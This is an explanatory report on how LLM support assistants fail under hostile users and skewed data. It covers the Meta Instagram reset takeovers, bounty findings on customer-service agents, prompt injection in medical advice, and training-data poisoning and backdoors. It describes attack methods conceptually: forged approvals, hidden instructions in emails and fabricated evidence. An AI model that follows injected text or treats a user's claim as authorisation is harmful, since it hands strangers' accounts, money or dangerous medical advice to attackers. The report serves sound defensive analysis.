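# How robust are LLM-based support assistants to hostile users and skewed data?

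## What is a support assistant, and what can go wrong with it?

A support assistant is a system that uses a large language model to talk directly with people and help them. A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train it further on sample answers and people's ratings so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Companies use support assistants for customer service. Health services, schools and public agencies also use them.

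An account-recovery assistant helps customers who have lost a password, and may be able to send a reset link or change the email address on file. A health assistant answers questions about symptoms and medicines. An emotional-support assistant talks with people who are lonely, anxious or in distress. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines a narrower class of assistants that plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf. The account-recovery assistant belongs to that class. The other two may only talk, but they can still do harm because people act on their answers.

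Robustness is how well an assistant keeps doing its job when inputs are hostile, misleading or unlike its training data. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, separate two cases. In one, somebody manipulates the input on purpose. In the other, nobody does, but the model meets a situation that its training data did not cover. Their formal definition, slightly simplified, covers both:

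min over θ, max over ε: L(x) + α·L(x′) + β·d(x, x′)

θ denotes the model's parameters, and ε an alteration that turns an ordinary input x into x′. L measures the error, d measures how far apart the two results are, and α and β are weights. The formula takes the maximum over a permitted set of alterations, so it measures how a model performs under the worst one, whereas most published scores are averages. For unfamiliar inputs, Zhang and colleagues accept either a correct answer or an admission that the model does not know. The definition does not specify what counts as an error, which is hard to decide for a support assistant because the answer that pleases a user can be the harmful one.

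### The parts of an assistant

Suppose a customer writes that she cannot log in. Before the model processes her message, software inserts the system prompt ahead of it. The system prompt contains instructions from the operator, the company or agency that runs the assistant. These instructions set out the assistant's role, tone and rules, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity before changing an email address. The conversation so far, including her new message, follows the system prompt.

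Many assistants then search a collection of help pages, leaflets or websites and add the most relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives all of this as one long text and outputs either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, which is a program that looks up an order, sends a code or changes a record. Software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. Some assistants also have a memory, a store of notes from one conversation that the software loads into the next.

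The weak point is that the model reads instructions and data as one long text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of these systems' security flaws to this shared channel and compares the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Training can teach a model to prioritize the operator's instructions over a sentence in a retrieved web page, but the input has no barrier between the two. Memory prolongs the problem, because a bad instruction saved in the assistant's notes today can take effect next week.

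### Four ways in

Problems in a support assistant can come from the conversation, third-party text, training data, or user feedback. Attackers can exploit any of these, and each can also cause problems when nobody intends harm.

| Way in | Deliberate attack | Unintended skew | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A thief poses as an account's owner and asks for a reset link | A patient leaves out the symptom that matters and gets false reassurance | Another customer in the attack; the patient in the accident |
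| Third-party text | Someone hides an instruction in an email or web page that the assistant will process | A search returns a dosage leaflet that is ten years out of date | Usually the user |
| Training data | Someone plants false medical claims on pages that developers collect | Most of the text comes from one language or one social group | People who ask about the planted subject; people whom the data leave out |
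| User feedback | A group of users rewards harmful answers | Users rate agreeable answers above accurate ones | Later users |

The operator can lose in any of these cases, through refunds, leaked records or lawsuits. But the person who loses most may be outside the conversation. For example, when an assistant gives a thief access to someone's account, the owner isn't there to object.

A hostile user is a person who talks to an assistant in order to make it harm someone or break its operator's rules. One method is the jailbreak, a message that gets a model to break its own safety rules. NIST gives two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is that a model has competing objectives, so an attacker can set its training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The second is that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than general training does, so a model may understand a request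 in a rare language without having learned to refuse it. An attacker can also steal an account without a jailbreak by lying about his identity. If the assistant accepts the lie, it sends him a password reset link, as its operator designed it to do. Attackers have taken over people's Instagram accounts through a support assistant.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. A user can type this text directly, or a third party can plant it in material the model reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. NIST points out that the victim of the indirect form is often the user. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the last month of messages. When the user asks an agent to summarize the inbox, the agent also forwards the messages. An attacker can send the same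 email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

Data poisoning means deliberately planting false or harmful material in data that a model learns from or looks up. A poisoned document doesn't need to contain a command, as an injected instruction does; a false statement about a drug is enough. Sources disagree about how easily outsiders can poison training data. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) rank attacks by the access they require. They rank attacks through user input as the easiest, since anyone can try them, and attacks on training data as the hardest, expecting them mostly from insiders and states. NIST's account suggests that outsiders can reach at least the first stage of a language model's training, because developers gather text from so many websites that an attacker may be able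 to buy some of them. NIST adds that poisoning a relatively small share of the data may be enough.

Skewed data misrepresents the people the assistant serves or what is good for them, whether or not anyone intended it. Poisoning is one cause. A more ordinary cause is that some people write a great deal online, or appear often in medical records, and others hardly at all.

The oldest well-known failure came through user feedback. In 2016, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and updated it in real time from its exchanges with users. According to NIST, users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down immediately. Even sincere ratings can unintentionally make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

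### Red teams and the attackers they imitate

Operators try to find such failures first, for example by hiring people to cause them. A red team is a group of authorised testers who imitate hostile or at-risk users. NIST's *red team* glossary entry, written for computer security in general, describes people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". A blue team defends and repairs the gaps that the red team exposes. Verma and colleagues trace red teaming to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet side. The method later spread to computer security, airport security and, more recently, language models.

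The phrase "malicious red team" confuses red teams with the attackers they imitate, who are the threat. Red teams normally work with the owner's permission and report what they find. Someone who attacks an assistant without permission is a hostile user, even if they call themselves a red team.

Verma and colleagues compare ordinary evaluation to rerunning a fixed set of software tests, and red teaming to discovering new bugs and writing tests for them. According to *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), organisers of most red-teaming exercises on generative AI gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to bring out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to fix faults and test later models. It also raises the question of who decides what counts as undesirable. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that a red team should also examine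 how an organisation governs a system and whether the design rested on sound assumptions.

That decision shows up in the threat model, which describes the system, its weaknesses, its users and the harm that may follow. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares two real examples. In the first, a company's assistant can read and send email, and attackers who know something about the system try to make it hand over private data. A well-defended assistant ignores malicious instructions in emails and alerts human staff. In the second, a general chatbot with some knowledge of law talks with ordinary people who may know little about law or AI. It might give false legal advice, and a user who relies on that advice in court could be fined. A well-defended chatbot declines to give the advice or points to a reliable source.

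A test built for the first case provides very little evidence about the second. Testers could try every hidden instruction they know on the legal chatbot, record no leak, and never notice that it invents precedents for people who ask honest questions. CSET compares this to a bank that gives its red team lockpicks, although a thief is more likely to talk an employee into opening the vault. When the team fails to pick the lock, the bank's managers believe it is safe. The problem is even clearer in emotional support, where an assistant could withstand every jailbreak and still agree with everything a despairing person believes about himself.

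The available tools tend to reinforce the mistake. CSET examined 23 resources for AI red teaming and found that ready-made benchmarks use a fixed threat model and a fixed list of prompts, so they may miss failures that develop over several turns of conversation. Gabriel and colleagues similarly argue that AI evaluation in general concentrates on the model and is poorly suited to detecting harm that arises from interactions between the assistant and the people around it.

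### Averages and worst cases

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or attacked tasks in which the assistant fails. If an attacker tries ten times on each of ten tasks and succeeds once, the rate is 1% when measured by attempts and 10% when measured by tasks.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight kinds of jailbreak against three small open models. For harmful requests translated into less common languages, the success rate was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. It was 2.7% when an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers against a written scale) assessed whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers looked through 50 of one model's final answers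 and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

Even a sound success rate is an average, and an attacker is interested in the best attempt. Say each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, independently of the others. A single attempt then fails with probability 0.99, and 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

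If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the model is no weaker on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

Real attempts are not independent, however, and three published tests of Claude models show how far off the formula can be. The most recent is in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model. An automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan made 200 prompt-injection attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, with detectors for injected text switched on. Of the two older tests, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a 2024 model on five tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt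 injections better than rivals* reported on the other, a different Gray Swan benchmark. The fourth column of the table applies the formula to the average success rate.

| Model and source | Average success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | nearly 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
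| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% (18 of 40 scenarios) |

The observed figures are lower because tasks differ in difficulty. In an extreme case, if one task in a hundred always breaks and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but repeated attempts never break more than that one task. Successes are concentrated in certain tasks, and an average doesn't show which ones.

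Attackers who learn, however, succeed more often. When CAISI and British government testers designed new attacks for the 2024 model in place of the standard ones, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%. A low success rate for old attacks may therefore mean only that nobody has tried hard yet. Large-scale efforts usually find a weakness. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest with more than 250,000 attempts, in which all 13 leading models failed at least once, though some failed far more often than others.

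Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer, without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an old, small model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each. Their LLM judge labelled at least one answer harmful for half of the requests, although some of the output was incoherent or off topic.

Failures also differ in severity. The five tasks in CAISI's test ranged from sending a harmless email to copying a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom, but an overall success rate weights them all equally. CAISI therefore recommends reporting the rate for each task separately, and warns against dismissing a severe outcome because it is rare.

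## How do hostile users turn a support assistant against other people?

In spring 2026, thieves took over Instagram accounts by asking a support assistant to send password resets to their own email addresses. Meta, which owns Instagram, said this affected up to 20,225 people.

### The Instagram takeovers

Meta built the assistant because people who lost their accounts had struggled for years to get any reply from the company. The US National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2024) published a letter to Meta, supported by 41 attorneys general, that quotes the owner of a blocked business account whose every attempt at contact had failed. Engadget's *Meta says it's fixing its broken support system* reported that some users had found small claims court a more reliable way to get help.

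In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta conceded that support "hasn't always met expectations" and announced a test of an AI assistant on Facebook. It also promised simpler verification and better recognition of the devices and places people usually log in from. In March 2026, Meta launched the assistant worldwide (Meta, 2026). It typically replied in under five seconds and could act on account problems, including by resetting passwords. Meta said these actions would come to Facebook first and Instagram later. Help for people who could not log in at all began with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

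Hackers seem to have noticed the weakness almost at once. The news site 404 Media found that they had known of it since March, according to MacRumors (2026). The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to April 17 and Meta's discovery of it to May 31, so the flaw was open for at least 44 days.

It became public on the last of those days. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions spread on the messaging app Telegram, and that weekend pro-Iranian images appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* named the cosmetics retailer Sephora as another victim. Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, also lost control of her accounts. She told Reuters that getting back in took five to ten minutes (*High-profile Meta AI chatbot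 breach spotlights security risks of automation*). Other thieves wanted money from short usernames, which sell for high prices. The hackers claimed that those they stole were worth more than half a million dollars.

Meta confirmed to reporters that someone had hacked the Obama White House account but denied that they had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

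Someone who steals an account can also harm people other than its owner. The thief can read private messages, and the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) warns that thieves can pose as the owner to defraud the owner's contacts.

On June 1, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the company had resolved the issue. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels said that the method still worked. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported some developers' claim that Meta had removed only a button and left the underlying route open. But in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta wrote that it had switched the tool off on May 31 and cancelled every reset link the flaw had produced. Some of the later reports may come from people who were slow to notice an earlier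 theft, but neither side has published enough to establish whether the flaw remained open.

The figure of 20,225 comes from Meta's filing in Maine, where 30 of those people live. It covers users without two-factor authentication (a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone) whose password someone reset through the tool and whose account an intruder had probably entered. That is about 460 accounts a day over 44 days. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gave the figure as a minimum, but SecurityWeek noted that Meta considers it a maximum, because some resets may have come from the real owners.

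Reports also conflict on whether two-factor authentication helped. Quartz (2026) wrote that the flaw let attackers bypass it, while Meta wrote in its letter that attackers could log in only if the owner had not turned it on. Meta is probably right, because the hackers behind the Telegram video said the same, according to Krebs on Security, and they had no obvious reason to play down their own method.

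### A claim in place of proof

Account security normally has three separate steps: a person claims an identity ("this is my account"), the person proves it (authentication), and the system decides what that person may do (authorisation). A password reset link usually goes to the email address on file because only the owner should be able to open that inbox, so opening the link serves as proof of identity.

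Meta's system sent the link to an address that the requester had supplied, so opening it proved only that the requester controlled that inbox. The procedure still looked like authentication, but it no longer checked whether the requester owned the account.

Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) calls an assistant used this way a "confused deputy", a term from the 1980s for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. To help customers, the assistant must be authorized to change the password on every account it serves, so a thief can ask it to change a stranger's. If the system checks only whether the assistant may make the change, the request will always pass, so it has to check whether the person asking may make it.

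Some other evidence of ownership seems to have counted. MacRumors and others concluded that Meta relied partly on whether the request came from a familiar place. The strength of such evidence depends on how much harder it is for a thief to produce than for an owner, which a simple ratio expresses:

strength = P(evidence | owner) / P(evidence | thief)

In a hypothetical example, 95% of owners and 5% of thieves appear to be in a familiar place. A familiar location then multiplies the odds that the requester is the owner by 19 (95/5). Once thieves learn about the check and fake their location, 95% of them pass too, so the multiplier falls to 1 and the check no longer helps distinguish owners from thieves.

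A plausible story is also not enough to authorise a request. Thieves can describe a lost phone or a forgotten password as well as owners can, and a language model makes it easy to write the description in fluent English. In the Meta case, attackers barely needed a story. They said the account was theirs and asked for the change.

### Was it an ordinary bug?

In its letter, Meta says that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames "a bug in a separate code path". That code should have compared the address in the request with the address on file and rejected a mismatch. If that is right, the incident has little to do with language models, because a web form that lacked the same check would have sent out the same links.

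The programmer Simon Willison, who has written about prompt injection for years, thought that the Meta case hardly qualified as an example of it. Willison (2026) saw the mistake as connecting a support bot to an action that could hand over an account in one step. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model privileged actions "without privileged access controls". Other experts consulted by Reuters did call the attack prompt injection. That label fits poorly, because the attackers openly asked for a service that the assistant existed to provide, and the only problem with the request was who had sent it.

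One way to test Meta's explanation is to change one part of the system at a time. If a web form replaced the assistant but still didn't check the email address, the theft would still work. Restoring the check would stop the theft even with the assistant in place, however the thief worded the request. A better model would not have been a dependable substitute for the check, because an owner who has lost access to an old inbox might send exactly the same message as the thief. Consistent with this analysis, Meta said it would fix the check before relaunching the tool, and the letter does not mention retraining the model.

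Meta is probably right about the immediate cause. Its claim that the tool worked properly is harder to accept, because it counts only the conversation as "the tool" and leaves out the check that made the conversation safe. Customers deal with the whole system. The language model also affects how such a bug arises and how long it survives. A recovery form can offer a short menu, such as the two addresses already on file, and testers can try every option. They can't try every request that someone might type into a chat window, so the code behind it has to reject any invalid request the model passes along.

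In two smaller incidents, users manipulated chatbots that had little power. Reuters recalls that someone tricked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into selling an SUV for $1. In Brejlová's *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, a Czech news report, the security expert Chema Alonso gets a comic shop's chatbot to write computer code at the shop's expense. Both chatbots broke their operators' rules more plainly than Meta's assistant did, but neither gave a stranger control of anybody's account. Brejlová notes that the danger of a company chatbot depends on the permissions its operator grants it and how closely the operator supervises it.

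### What a bounty hunter found at other companies

Meta's case involved one missing check at one company. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the security firm Intigriti, looked at customer-service agents more widely and presented the results at the hacker conference DEF CON 34. In a few weekends he earned more than $50,000 in bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes a wide range of consequences. The last column of the table gives the main point of failure in general terms.

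| Consequence | Who suffers | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| A scam email reaches a customer from the company's real support address | The customer | The check on who was writing, and the model, which produced the scam on request |
| Private account details or support conversations reach a stranger | Another customer | Usually the identity check; sometimes the model, which followed an outsider's instruction |
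| A stranger gets the assistant to act on someone else's account | Another customer | The identity check |
| A stranger gets past a login code or a security question | Another customer | The limit on guesses, or a question that was too easy |
| Login codes for the company's own accounts on other services leak out | The company | The model, which followed an outsider's instruction |
| The assistant grants a refund that nobody approved | The company | The model, which treated a forged approval as real |
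| Customers receive false information, such as an invented discount code | Other customers and the company | The search system, which treated a user's post as company policy |

These findings include both software and language model failures, which complicates the argument over which to blame. Many of the identity failures are ordinary software bugs. In one, two programs interpreted the same email address differently, and the assistant returned a stranger's data to someone who had logged in under his own name. De Ceukelaire also took over an account through an automated phone line by guessing digits. That attack doesn't require a language model to fail, and phone menus are much older than chatbots.

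In the refund example, which uses a placeholder company name, the attacker writes a message that appears to contain an earlier approval from staff, and the assistant pays out $4,200. The email system delivers the message correctly, but the model treats a customer's words as a decision by the company. NIST traced this weakness to the shared channel for instructions and data. Here persuasion does fully replace authorisation, because the model accepts a false permission supplied by the attacker, whereas Meta's attackers benefited from a check that did not run.

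Human approval did not reliably help. Some companies have an employee confirm actions that the assistant drafts. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe messages that look harmless to the employee while the assistant processes different content. The false discount code would also reach the employee with a citation, just as information from a genuine company document would.

The write-up describes only successful attacks. It shows which failures are possible but not how often attacks succeed, because it doesn't say how many assistants De Ceukelaire tried or how many withstood him. *Wild Chatbots*, a measurement study, gives a better idea of how common weak chatbots are. Landerer, Martinez and colleagues examined 20 ready-made chatbot plugins, which website owners install instead of building their own, and identified thousands of sites that used plugins with serious vulnerabilities. One group of eight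 faulty plugins served more than 1,500 websites. A small shop that installs such a plugin probably has nobody who could find its flaws.

### Why thieves go to the help desk

Thieves deceived support staff long before chatbots existed. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human employees and as easy to trick. Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Reuters that scams used to target people and now target AI agents too.

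Account recovery is an especially attractive target because it exists for people who have lost the usual proof that an account is theirs. An honest customer may have a new phone and an old email address that no longer works, and will never get back in if the company insists on the usual evidence. Relaxing the checks lets in more owners but also gives thieves more opportunity. Meta reported in December 2025 that recovery of hacked accounts in the United States and Canada had become more than 30% more successful that year. That is good for owners, but a higher success rate isn't enough to establish that the checks are sound, since careless checks would raise it too.

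Urgency adds to the pressure. A business that sells through Instagram loses income every day that it can't log in, so an impatient message is no sign of fraud. But delay gives the real owner time to see a warning and object, and an assistant that settles the matter in seconds leaves almost no time for that. Wong had received several notices of attempted resets, and her password still changed without her knowledge.

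The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before making such a change. Perhaps many would have, but human staff are a weak benchmark. According to the same article, thieves used to steal valuable usernames by bribing telecom employees to move a victim's phone number to another device. Thefts through an assistant are easier to repeat, though. A bribe or a convincing phone call works on one employee, who may be off duty the next day or become suspicious on hearing the same story a third time. Anyone who hears about a flaw in an assistant can use it at any hour, and Telegram users could learn this one from a short video.

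Users who lost their accounts to the thieves told 404 Media that they had no way to escalate the problem to a human. One advantage of automation is that the operator can withdraw a faulty assistant everywhere at once, whereas retraining a call centre takes weeks. Meta says it withdrew the assistant on the day it discovered the thefts, more than six weeks after they began.

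## Can planted text or poisoned data make a health assistant give dangerous advice?

Unlike the thieves who took over Instagram accounts, who had to talk to Meta's assistant themselves, an attacker can make a health assistant endanger a patient without joining the conversation, by tampering with the text the model learned from or the text it reads while answering. A patient can also cause an error by asking a question that assumes something false. Researchers have produced false or dangerous answers to medical questions in all three ways. But their experiments gave the attacker very different amounts of power, and the practical risk depends on how easily a real attacker could get the same power.

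### Misinformation in the training data

Much of the text used in pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, comes from public web pages. Nobody can check all of it, so a model learns some false medical claims even without an attacker.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much more harmful a model's answers become when an attacker plants misinformation in its training data. They used AI to write false medical articles to insert into the Pile, a popular public training dataset. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they produced 150,000 articles within 24 hours. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words and word fragments) with vaccine misinformation. This was 0.001% of the data, or about 2,000 articles, and it raised the amount of harmful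 content in the model's answers by 4.8%.

A rise of 4.8% is modest, and its importance for patients depends on how often the model gave harmful answers before the attack. The researchers measured the rise with adversarial prompts, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, so patients asking ordinary questions might see a smaller effect or none.

More worryingly, the most popular open benchmarks for medical models could not detect the poisoned ones, according to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works. A general medical exam has few questions on any one subject, so a model can learn falsehoods about vaccines and still get nearly the same score. The team also showed that a program collecting training data may copy a false article that visitors to the web page can't see. Their example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening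 a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

Alber and colleagues' defence checks a model's answers instead of its training data. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between terms, such as a drug and a disease it treats. Software picks out the medical claims in an answer, looks for each one in the graph, and flags the answer if any claim has no match. In a simulation, this defence caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, and about four in five of its flags were correct.

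The second figure would probably be much lower in a real service, where harmful answers are rarer. If half of the passages in the test were harmful, the screen wrongly flagged slightly more than a fifth of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only one passage in 1,000 were harmful, the screen would usually catch it but would also flag more than 200 harmless passages. Somebody would have to check all of these, or the assistant would have to withhold many good answers.

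### Why 250 documents can matter more than a percentage

Alber and colleagues expressed the attack as a share of the training data, as most earlier researchers had done. If a fixed share is what counts, the number of documents an attacker needs is

n = r × D / k

where r is the share of training tokens that must be false, D is the total number of tokens and k is the number of tokens per document. Take an r of 0.1%, a value from earlier experiments, and documents of 1,680 tokens. An attacker would then need about 7,100 documents to poison a model trained on 12 billion tokens, and about 155,000 for one trained on 260 billion. Larger models would be safer simply because their developers use more text.

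Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish after an unusual string of characters. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

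One hundred poisoned documents were too few to make the backdoor work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

The likely explanation is that clean text does little to undo the poisoning. The trigger appears only in poisoned documents, so clean text never shows the model a different continuation. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of poisoned text in a larger dataset. Developers therefore can't rely on a growing dataset alone for protection, since it gives attackers more places to plant text while the amount they need hardly changes.

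The finding that 250 web pages can make a model produce gibberish does not show that they can make a health assistant recommend the wrong drug. Gibberish is a nuisance, but patients can see that something has gone wrong. Patients are also very unlikely to type the trigger by accident, so an attacker would need another way to deliver it, such as placing it on a page that the assistant retrieves. And a model trained on 250 false articles about a common vaccine is also trained on a huge number of accurate ones, whereas a made-up string has no accurate text to compete with. This may be why Alber and colleagues used about 2,000 articles for a fairly small effect, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

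Souly and colleagues came closer to producing a dangerous assistant by poisoning the data for fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that shapes how a model responds. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the models refused normally and did about as well as before on standard tests, so an operator running the usual checks would probably find nothing wrong. Many companies buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors. An attacker could try to join one of these contractors, but researchers have studied that risk less than the risk from public web pages.

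Backdoors can also fade. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect of a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that developers apply before release, and they call earlier findings on the question inconclusive. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

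NIST thought outsiders could poison training data, while Verma and colleagues expected that mostly insiders and states could. These results favour NIST's view, because anyone can write 250 documents. Anthropic argues, however, that the attacker's main problem is getting a page into a developer's dataset at all, rather than writing enough text, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. Getting a page in may also be feasible. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. NIST therefore seems right that outsiders can plant the text, but Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carry out a complete attack, from planting text to making a finished assistant misbehave.

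### Instructions slipped into a patient's message

Changing what a model reads during a conversation is much quicker than poisoning its training data, since the attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a model. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack on three small commercial models, chosen because health services with limited budgets often use small models.

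The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, each a conversation of six turns. In one, a pregnant woman describes her nausea, the model asks about her symptoms, and in the third turn she requests a treatment. The researchers' software added hidden instructions to that request. The attack succeeded if the model's next recommendation was unsafe, which in this scenario meant thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. Two turns later, after a question about safety, the researchers checked whether the model was still giving the unsafe advice. They ran each scenario three times per model with the hidden instructions and three times without them.

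In the less dangerous scenarios, the hidden text used details of the patient's case to make a poor treatment, such as red ginseng for diabetes, seem reasonable. In the most dangerous ones, it supplied fabricated evidence, including guidelines and study summaries falsely attributed to reputable sources.

| Model | Unsafe recommendation after the injection | Still present two turns later |
|---|---|---|
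| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without an injection, the models made an unsafe recommendation in only 4 of 108 conversations, so the hidden text clearly caused the failures.

Five clinicians sorted the scenarios by potential harm. The attack succeeded in all 27 moderate-harm conversations. Lee and colleagues report success rates of 93.3% for high harm and 91.7% for extreme harm, but they appear to have swapped the two figures. The five extreme scenarios account for 45 conversations, whereas 91.7% is 33 successes out of 36. Either way, the models were highly vulnerable at every level. The overall success rate would still be about 90% without the 45 conversations about ginseng, in which the attack always succeeded.

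Claude 3 Haiku was the only model that refused to recommend thalidomide, and it refused in all three attempts. It also resisted some attempts to obtain oxycodone, an opioid, for a cough.

In the opioid scenarios, half of the attacked conversations still contained the bad recommendation at the last turn, but so did 10 of the 36 conversations without an attack, in a milder form. Opioids have a legitimate place in pain treatment, and a long conversation about pain can drift towards them without an attack, so the attack may not account for all of the persistence. The ginseng advice persisted most, in 41 of 45 conversations, possibly because it seems harmless enough that the model doesn't withdraw it when asked a follow-up question about safety.

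In October 2025, the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario on three leading models, five times each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times. In the remaining run, Claude started to use the injected content and then corrected itself. None of the three recommended thalidomide without the injection.

Five successes in five runs can't establish a success rate of 100%. An attack that works 55% of the time will succeed five times in a row about one time in 20 (0.55^5 ≈ 5%). The researchers had also refined the attack, placing the hidden text before the patient's first message instead of her third. The test therefore can't show whether the larger models were weaker or stronger than the small ones. It does show that a model ranked among the best in the world in late 2025 could still recommend thalidomide to a pregnant woman.

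Those models are now at least a generation old. Newer ones resist injected instructions better in other settings, as Claude Fable 5.1 did in Gray Swan's coding scenarios. But most of those attacks were meant to make a model take an action, whereas a health assistant can do harm just by relying on false information when it gives advice.

### Why the model can't tell who wrote the text

The shared channel that NIST described explains much of this. Markers in the input separate the operator's part from the user's part, but in Lee and colleagues' experiments the attacker's text was inside the user's part. Even a model that always put the operator's rules above the user's wishes could not have distinguished that text from what the patient wrote herself.

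Fabricated evidence is a second problem. A good health assistant should change its answer when guidelines change, and patients do paste in articles they have found, but a model has trouble distinguishing a fake summary in the right format from a real one. Training the model to ignore planted commands offers little protection against fake evidence.

Later work at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, supports this. For a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, researchers took real hospital discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each, with no instruction to the model. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Several models repeated this as ordinary guidance, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026). The team ran more than a million prompts through nine models, including health myths from Reddit and versions of the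 same claim in neutral or emotional language. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that a claim's style affected these models' responses more than its truth did.

Planted text doesn't have to be false to influence a health assistant's advice. In *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, Shryock (2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%, or about one additional answer in eight. Mount Sinai's *Drug Ads Can Influence AI Treatment Recommendations, Study Finds* (2026) notes that the effect appeared even where several treatments were appropriate, so many of the affected patients might have come to no harm. Labelling outside text is one of the obvious defences against injection, but the advertisement influenced the advice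 despite its label, which suggests that a label alone isn't enough.

### Who could get at the text

Lee and colleagues write that prompt injection needs no privileged access, which is true of some forms. But both of their experiments assumed quite a lot of access, because the attacker could change the patient's message on its way to the model. Outside a laboratory, this would take a malicious browser extension, a compromised plug-in or control of the software between the patient and the model.

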